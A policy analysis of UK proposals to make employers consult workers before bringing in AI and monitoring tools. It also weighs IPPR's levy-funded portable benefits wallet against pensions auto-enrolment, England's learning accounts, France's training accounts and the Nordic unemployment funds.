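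The government's definition covers tools that collect, track or analyse information about workers, or use it to make decisions, whether or not they involve AI. The retailer's scheduling program would count because it uses people's availability and sales, but the customer service chatbot probably would not. Option B would therefore deal with some of the ways AI makes jobs worse, but would give workers little say over AI that replaces them.

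The government also has a poor idea of how common monitoring is. It cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, and 2023 research by the data protection regulator with a figure of one in five. These are different surveys, so the difference may not reflect a rise in monitoring. Other estimates it reports range from 20% to 85%, probably because researchers define monitoring differently. The government asked respondents for evidence on whether there is a problem to solve, which makes it easier to conclude later that there is too little evidence to act.

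In its response, the TUC argued that employers introduce monitoring without the consultation and negotiation needed to do it fairly and well. It cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey is old and covers only one union's members, so it is better evidence of a grievance among them than of how workers feel nationally.

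The CWU strongly supported option B and would accept a code only as an addition to it. It wants employers to hand over their data protection and equality assessments, and wants workers to have ownership interests in data about them. It acknowledged that monitoring can help with safety, training and fraud prevention, but said good examples were the exception.

Gleb Tsipursky made a different criticism, arguing that telling workers about a system is of little use if they can't correct its mistakes. *Labour's workplace AI rules need a worker challenge right* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposed that employers keep the evidence behind disputed decisions, name a person with the authority to reverse them, and delay dismissing workers or taking away their shifts until someone has reviewed the case. This would deal with errors that consultation can't, because representatives who approve a system can't know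 that it will later record someone's hours wrongly. Tsipursky also proposed giving unions anonymised summaries of the challenges so that they could spot repeated errors.

Employers' advisers were more worried about extra rules. Stephanie Lees of the law firm Pinsent Masons said a duty to consult would add "a further layer of oversight" for companies that already face UK and EU data protection law, local employment law and the EU's AI Act. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, asked whether the proposals would bring clarity or simply more complexity. TechRadar, in *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*, preferred non-statutory guidance because it would affect employers less.

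The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the question was still open in early December. The CWU wrote on 30 October that ministers had not yet indicated a preference and that business would probably oppose option B. On 3 December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reported growing fears that employers were too quick to mine workers' personal data.

The prime minister changed in July, the same month that Kate Dearden, as minister for employment rights, and Kanishka Narayan, as minister for AI, signed the foreword to the consultation. The Department for Business and Trade published it, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is now responsible for the Make Work Pay reforms. Labour made the promise as a party, so a change of prime minister doesn't cancel it, but ministers who didn't write the three options may feel freer to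 drop one. Option B would take longer than the others because it would need an Act of Parliament.

### Cost and delay

The case against a duty to consult is that it would cost employers money and slow the adoption of useful technology. The UK government, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, warns that small firms may lack the staff and expertise to consult properly. It also warns that long talks could put employers off technology that would make them more productive.

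Suppose the retailer's annual wage bill is £4.8 million and the scheduling program would save 3% of that, or £12,000 a month. If six representatives and two managers each spend 20 hours on the consultation, at an average cost of £20 an hour, their time costs £3,200. A month's delay would cost almost four times as much in lost savings, and a six-month delay would cost £72,000. The government asked about time limits of one, three and six months, and the choice between them could therefore matter more to employers than any other detail.

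However, some of that £12,000 is not a loss to the economy. If the program saves money by cutting hours that staff wanted to work, they still earn that money during a month's delay. The loss is larger where AI does something new or better, such as catching prescription errors, because patients also have to wait for it. A sensible duty would let employers introduce urgent safety systems first and consult soon afterwards.

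Consultation can also overlap with testing, so it needn't delay a project by its full length. Employers usually test new software before relying on it, and the government suggests piloting a monitoring system with a group of workers and adjusting it in response to their comments. If the retailer would have spent a month on a trial anyway, a month's consultation during the trial wouldn't delay the project.

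Unions reply that consultation can save money. The TUC (2026) rejects the idea that involving workers is a "brake on innovation", because workers understand the tasks and risks in a way that boards and technology companies do not. If bad rotas would drive 15 of the retailer's staff to leave each year, at £2,000 each to replace, fixing the rotas would save £30,000 a year, enough to pay for a delay of two and a half months.

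That figure is invented, and the published evidence for such savings is weaker than supporters suggest. The TUC cites a Microsoft report that links workers' voice in the design of AI to higher productivity, but inviting workers to help design a tool is quite different from consulting them because the law requires it. The government cites Gallup research in which business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. But Gallup measures how committed people feel to their work, not whether they were consulted, and people may also feel more committed because their unit is doing well. The Finnish study is better evidence because it found no sign that a right to representation put firms off investing.

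The complaint about overlapping rules has a fairly good answer. Employers must already carry out data protection assessments for high-risk monitoring, and these contain much of what the CWU wants them to share. Showing a finished assessment to representatives takes little extra work, though an employer might write a less candid one if it knew staff would read it. For multinationals, a British duty that accepted documents prepared under EU law would avoid some duplication.

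Small firms have a stronger complaint, because the fixed costs of a consultation are spread over fewer employees. A £3,200 consultation would cost the retailer about £11 per employee, but it would cost a firm of 20 people £160 per employee. This supports a simpler procedure for small firms and a duty limited to systems that affect pay, hours, discipline or jobs, which would exclude tools such as spelling checkers.

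The choice of penalty could also deal with delay. If a tribunal could suspend a system until the employer had consulted, the retailer would gain nothing by skipping a month of talks, because it would lose the £12,000 later and also have to rewrite its rotas. A suspension would cost far less than 180 days' pay for everyone, and the cost would rise with the value of the system. But the retailer could still hold every meeting, reject every suggestion and switch the system on the next morning.

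## A levy and a portable benefits wallet

IPPR writes in its summary that "portable benefits" would be particularly important for workers who have little chance to exercise influence through a workplace. A freelance translator, for example, has no employer to consult them, and an agency temp may have moved to another warehouse before a consultation begins.

### How the money would move

The scheme has three parts: a levy to raise the money, a digital wallet whose options depend on each worker's job and needs, and accredited organisations (unions, worker collectives, and legal and training bodies) that provide the services.

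If the levy were £10 a month, a shop's payroll software could send it to the fund when it submits tax and pension contributions, and the fund would credit the shop worker's wallet. The worker might choose a union from the approved list, and the fund would pay the subscription. If the worker then took a job in a hotel, they would keep the wallet, unlike a training budget, which stays with the employer.

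IPPR says the levy would create a "shared fund", but also that workers would decide how to spend "their funds", which suggests individual accounts. The two are hard to reconcile because a shared fund works like insurance, where many people pay in and a few take out a lot, while people with individual accounts get back roughly what someone paid in for them.

As an illustration, a levy of £10 a month for each of 30 million employees would raise £3.6 billion a year, before running costs. How much each person gets would depend on how many people share the money.

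| Who shares the £3.6 billion | Number of people | Amount each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every employee | 30 million | £120 |
| One employee in ten | 3 million | £1,200 |
| People displaced by AI, if 1% of employees lost their jobs to it in a year | 300,000 | £12,000 |
| People displaced by AI, if 100,000 did | 100,000 | £36,000 |

Individual wallets are therefore the least generous design for someone who has just lost a job, but they would give everyone else something to spend, including people who want more power in their current job. IPPR could split the money, for example by putting £4 of each £10 into wallets and £6 into a fund for displaced workers, but each wallet would then receive only £48 a year.

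### Who would pay

IPPR calls the levy "auto-enrolled", a term from workplace pensions, where employers sign workers up and workers can opt out. That suggests workers would pay at least part of it, since few people would opt out of money that came entirely from their employer. But in a later article, Evans says IPPR wants the government to fund portable benefits. Both could be true if the state topped up workers' contributions, though IPPR could also be describing two different policies.

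A flat levy of £10 a month on workers would take 0.75% of a £16,000 salary and 0.2% of a £60,000 one. A percentage levy would be fairer to low earners, but it would also raise the question of whether people who paid more should have more in their wallets.

If firms paid the levy, workers might still bear much of the cost. In *Employment Rights Bill a stealth tax on workers, warns new IEA report*, Shackleton argues that employers recover the cost of compulsory benefits by giving smaller pay rises. Shackleton was writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank that opposed the bill, but the mechanism is plausible. An employer that budgets 3% for pay rises can give 2.7% and spend the rest on the levy. It can't hold pay below the minimum wage, so it might cut the hours of minimum-wage workers or hire fewer of them. Workers would lose little if they valued the wallet at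 £120, and more if they never used it.

If the government paid, the £3.6 billion would compete with other uses of public money, including higher unemployment benefits.

All three versions are hard to apply to freelancers, who have no employer to enrol them and may have dozens of clients, some of them abroad. The easiest way to collect their contributions would be through their tax returns, but they would then pay the whole levy themselves unless the state helped.

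### What £120 would buy

Union membership is the best match for a wallet of this size. Fees in Britain range from £5 to £20 a month (£60 to £240 a year), depending on earnings, according to the Open University's *Joining a trade union*. The cheapest rate at UVW, a small union that specialises in direct action, is £10.75 a month, or £129 a year, which is slightly more than the wallet would cover.

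Training costs far more than a year's £120 contribution. In France, the average course bought with a public training account in 2025 cost €1,785 and lasted 79 hours, according to Caisse des Dépôts, the state financial institution that runs the accounts. That is about £1,520 at 85p to the euro, or more than 12 years of contributions. British prices will differ, and many short online courses cost less than £120, but few of those would prepare someone for a new occupation.

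If a solicitor charged £200 an hour, £120 would buy 36 minutes of advice. That might be enough to check whether a redundancy offer is reasonable, but not to fight a case. A union can offer much more for the same money because most members don't need a lawyer in any given year, and their subscriptions help pay for those who do.

Unions protect this arrangement by limiting help for people who join only when they are in trouble. New UVW members can't apply for advice or representation in their first two months. The London School of Economics branch of UNISON, the public service union, offers only brief advice on problems that began before someone joined or within four weeks of joining (UNISON@LSE, 2025). An employer planning 50 redundancies has to consult for only 30 days, so someone who used the wallet to join UVW on the first day could still be waiting for individual help when the consultation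 ended. Workers would need to be persuaded to use the wallet to join a union while their jobs still seemed safe.

### What workers said they would do with £10

Organise asked workers to imagine they had £10 a month for things that support or protect them at work, and to choose up to three ways to spend it. The answers help in deciding which benefits to offer, but they are weak evidence of demand for the scheme. Organise didn't ask whether workers would give up £10 of their own pay, or whether they would prefer the £10 in cash. Since workers could choose up to three options, the answers also don't show how they would divide the money.

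Organise also asked whether individual support or collective power mattered more, and concluded that workers want "a real mix". Workers in health and education, where unions are common, tended to favour collective power. Younger people and those in the private sector leaned towards individual support, such as training, legal advice and financial protection. If workers spent the money in their wallets along these lines, much of the new money for unions would come from sectors where unions are already strong.

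Employees who feared monitoring and discipline said they wanted rules, consultation and collective bargaining, while freelancers feared falling fees and theft of their intellectual property and wanted protection across their whole industry. One freelancer's £120 wallet can't buy that, but 1,000 illustrators who pooled theirs would have £120,000, which might pay for standard contracts or help to fund a test case on copyright. Competition law would make it harder for them to agree minimum fees, because it generally treats self-employed people as businesses.

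### Accreditation and money for unions

Whoever decides which organisations count as "worker-power organisations" would control access to billions of pounds. A narrow list might include only independent unions and non-profit advice centres, while a broad one might also include IPSE, a membership body for the self-employed that offers legal helplines, mentoring, and illness and injury cover of up to £2,000. IPSE doesn't bargain with employers, but its services may suit a freelance designer better than a union's.

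Organise, a worker collective with over a million members, could also qualify. Its funding has come partly from social investors, including the Resolution Foundation's investment arm, as Simms and Slaughter disclose. If a quarter of its members each gave it £10 a year from their wallets, it would receive £2.5 million. Organise therefore has a possible financial interest in a policy that its own survey appears to support. This doesn't make the survey's results wrong, but it is a good reason to leave accreditation to a body independent of the organisations that would receive the money.

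A government that wanted to strengthen unions could go beyond putting them on the list and reserve part of each wallet for collective representation, or send unspent money to a union in the worker's sector. The best argument for doing so is that unions often win better pay for non-members too. Workers can benefit without joining, so they may spend too little on unions if left to choose for themselves. TUC polling also found that one in five workers, and one in three of those aged 18 to 24, had not heard of unions or did not know what they do. Workers who don't know what unions do would be more likely to choose a training company that advertised heavily than a union.

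The case against steering is that workers would be funding organisations they hadn't chosen, some of which campaign politically. Steering could also make unions dependent on ministers. A later government could remove them from the list or cut the levy, and a union that relied on wallet money would have to lay off organisers.

A neutral wallet could still give unions a lot of money without giving them more members. About 22% of UK employees belong to a union, according to GMB (2026), one of the largest unions. If the same share of the 30 million employees in the illustration used their wallets to pay for existing memberships, their subscriptions would use about £790 million a year. Those members would save money if firms or the state paid the levy. Restricting the wallet to new members would avoid spending the levy on existing memberships, but existing members would reasonably object that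 they had been paying for years.

### What pensions show about opting out

Automatic enrolment in pensions, which began in 2012, shows that most people stay in a scheme when someone else signs them up. Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* reports that 90% of eligible employees were saving into a workplace pension in 2025. Among new savers, 11% to 12% opted out, compared with 8% to 10% in the previous couple of years. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of existing savers stopped each quarter. The department also found that participation jumps at annual pay of £10,000, the point at which employers must enrol people.

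If 12% of the 30 million employees opted out of the levy, it would still raise about £3.2 billion. But workers have much more reason to stay in a pension. The minimum pension contribution is 8% of qualifying earnings, of which the worker pays 4%, the employer 3% and the government 1% through tax relief, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics*. A worker who opts out keeps their own 4% but loses the same amount from their employer and the government. A worker who opted out of an unmatched levy would lose only the right to spend their own £10 on a limited set of options, so the opt-out rate could easily be much higher.

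Pensions also work worst for the people IPPR most wants to reach. At private-sector employers with fewer than five staff, where unions are also unlikely to be present, only about 55% of eligible employees save into a pension. Vahey (2026) points out in *DWP data highlights savings gap as public sector pensions receive contributions* that self-employed people and some low earners are outside automatic enrolment. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *How does private pension saving change for workers moving from employee jobs* found that participation in private pensions fell substantially when people moved from employment to self-employment between 2009–10 and 2016–17. A benefit that workers can carry between employers may still lapse when they go freelance.

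For IPPR's proposal to work, people must also use the wallet once they are enrolled. A pension fund can invest a saver's money for 40 years without the saver doing anything, but a wallet doesn't benefit its owner until they choose something to buy.

### Learning accounts in England

England has already tried a virtual account for buying training. The Labour government first planned accounts in which people would save for courses. It dropped the idea after two years of research and testing because the public, training providers and banks all disliked it, according to the National Audit Office's *Individual Learning Accounts* (2002). This is a bad sign for a levy that workers would pay themselves.

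The government replaced the savings plan with subsidies in September 2000. The first million users could get £150 towards a course if they paid at least £25, and everyone could get discounts on other courses. Demand was far higher than officials expected. People opened 2.6 million accounts, and the scheme cost £273.4 million against a budget of £199 million.

Only 58% of the accounts had been used when the scheme closed, even though opening one normally required an application. Automatic wallets would also go to many people with no interest in them, so the share used could be lower. If 42% of the £3.6 billion went unspent, £1.5 billion would build up each year. Someone would have to decide whether that money stayed with the wallets' owners, went into a shared fund or returned to whoever had paid it.

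The way the government paid training companies made the fraud easy. A learner gave the company an account number, and the company entered the course in a database and confirmed after a week that the learning had started. The government then paid the company. Some companies searched the database for unused accounts and claimed payment for courses the account holders knew nothing about. Almost 9,000 companies had registered, and the government had decided not to check the quality of their teaching. It didn't notice that 13 of them had each registered more than 10,000 accounts.

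Ministers closed the scheme on 23 November 2001, after hearing that someone was offering account numbers for sale. The National Audit Office's *Department for Education and Skills Resource Account 2001-02* put fraudulent and irregular payments at about £97 million, or 35% of the scheme's total cost. Up to £67 million of this was fraud or serious irregularity. The rest mostly paid for real courses that broke the rules, for example because the learner hadn't paid the full personal contribution.

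Officials had thought the risk of fraud was low because each payment was small, and payments from a £120 wallet would be small too. A phone app could prevent the simplest version of this fraud by paying only after the owner approved the purchase. But a company could still persuade people to approve a worthless course, perhaps by offering them a gift card. Accreditation would have to check the quality of what organisations sell, which is expensive relative to such small sales.

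The accounts also did a poor job of reaching people with the greatest need. Young people with no qualifications made up 9% of users, while graduates made up a quarter. The National Audit Office notes that the scheme left learners to judge the quality of courses, although some learners were among those least able to do so.

### France's personal training account

France has kept a similar scheme running on a much larger scale. The *compte personnel de formation* gives people credit to spend on approved courses through a website and app. In 2025, users started 1.34 million courses at a cost of €2.38 billion (Caisse des Dépôts, 2025). Some 43% of users were jobseekers, and 60% had qualifications below the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam. France therefore did better than England at reaching people who might need help, and the share of jobseekers shows that an account can still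 be useful after its owner has lost a job.

The most popular purchase was a car driving licence. A licence can help someone get work, but many people would have paid for one anyway, and the government restricted this use in May 2024. Users also face a bewildering choice of courses. In a July 2026 report, the finance committee of the French Sénat counted 185,517 of them and described a very sharp rise in the cost to the state.

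France has struggled to control that cost. France compétences' *Le compte personnel de formation* (2026) describes a flat fee that most people in work have had to pay towards each course since May 2024. Because the fee is the same whatever the course costs, people can save money by buying one long course instead of two short ones. Caisse des Dépôts found that they did, and the average cost of a course for people not registered as jobseekers rose by 14% in 2025. The number of courses fell slightly from 1.39 million in 2024, but total spending rose by about 7%. A British wallet that charged a percentage of the price would avoid this.

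### Union-run unemployment insurance

In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, workers can insure themselves against unemployment through state-supported funds, many with close ties to unions. They can usually join a fund without joining the union, but many join both. The funds are probably partly why well over half of workers in Denmark and Sweden are union members. Norway, where the state runs unemployment insurance, has lower union membership than either, but still about twice Britain's rate, so other institutions must matter too.

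But when Sweden made its funds much more expensive in 2007, many workers left them, and union membership fell too. In Finland, a large fund with no union ties let workers get the insurance without paying for a union. IPPR's wallet would resemble the Finnish fund if workers could use it to buy legal advice and training from companies unconnected to unions. It might then improve the support workers get but do little for their collective power.

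The Nordic funds also provide an income, which IPPR's three-part plan does not clearly include. IPPR presents portable benefits as a modern form of "flexicurity", the Danish approach of letting firms hire and fire fairly easily while the state supports and retrains people who lose their jobs. IPPR promises "income support" in its summary, but lists only representation, training and legal help as things workers could buy with the wallet.

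Hertel-Fernandez (2026) addresses this directly in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, an American proposal to let certified unions and worker centres run unemployment funds alongside those of the states. People who lost their jobs could choose a union-run fund, which would pay their benefits, help them find work and connect them with retraining. Employers and workers would finance it through payroll contributions, with federal subsidies. The state would transfer enough money to cover each person's benefits, so a fund wouldn't go bankrupt if it attracted mostly people who were already unemployed. Polling for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, found at least half of voters in favour after they had heard arguments on both sides. Nobody has tried it in the United States, and British unions would need new staff and systems to do anything similar.

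### After losing a job to AI

Suppose a customer service adviser who earns £26,000 a year loses the job to a chatbot. If the adviser had spent nothing from the wallet for five years, it would hold £600, or six working days' pay. It would stop growing when the job ended, unless the state kept paying in.

The adviser would have done better to spend the wallet money on union membership from the start. A union could have represented the adviser during the redundancy consultation, checked the redundancy payment and perhaps negotiated a transfer to another team. It might also have persuaded the employer to keep more people. Most private-sector workers don't have this support now. But if the employer had still cut the job, the adviser would have had an empty wallet and had to live on redundancy pay, savings and state benefits.

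Retraining would require a shared fund or a much larger levy. Even a £1,520 course would help only if employers wanted the new skill and AI didn't soon make it less valuable. Someone with rent to pay may also be unable to study for long without an income. A government that mainly wanted to protect displaced workers could instead spend the same £3.6 billion on higher unemployment benefits and free courses for them. The wallet makes more sense as a way to pay for advice and representation before anything goes wrong.

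The wallet would be least useful to graduates whom firms never hire, because nobody would have paid a levy for them. They would need the government to credit their wallets before their first job.
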